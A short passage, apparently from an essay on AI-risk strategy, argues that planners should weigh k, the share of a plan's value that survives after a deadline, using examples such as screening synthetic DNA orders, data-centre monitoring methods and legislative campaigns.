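Planners who treat the window as an absolute deadline also ignore k, the share of a plan's value that survives after the window closes. If k is 40 per cent for the slow plan and zero for the quick one, then at a risk of 15 per cent the slow plan is worth 0.94 units and the quick one 0.72. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA have a high k, because they would help to prevent pandemics whatever happened with AI. A published method for monitoring data centres might also have a high k, since a government could still use it after the campaigners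 who paid for it had lost all their influence. A campaign to win one vote in a legislature has a k near zero, so its organisers need to be much surer of finishing in time.
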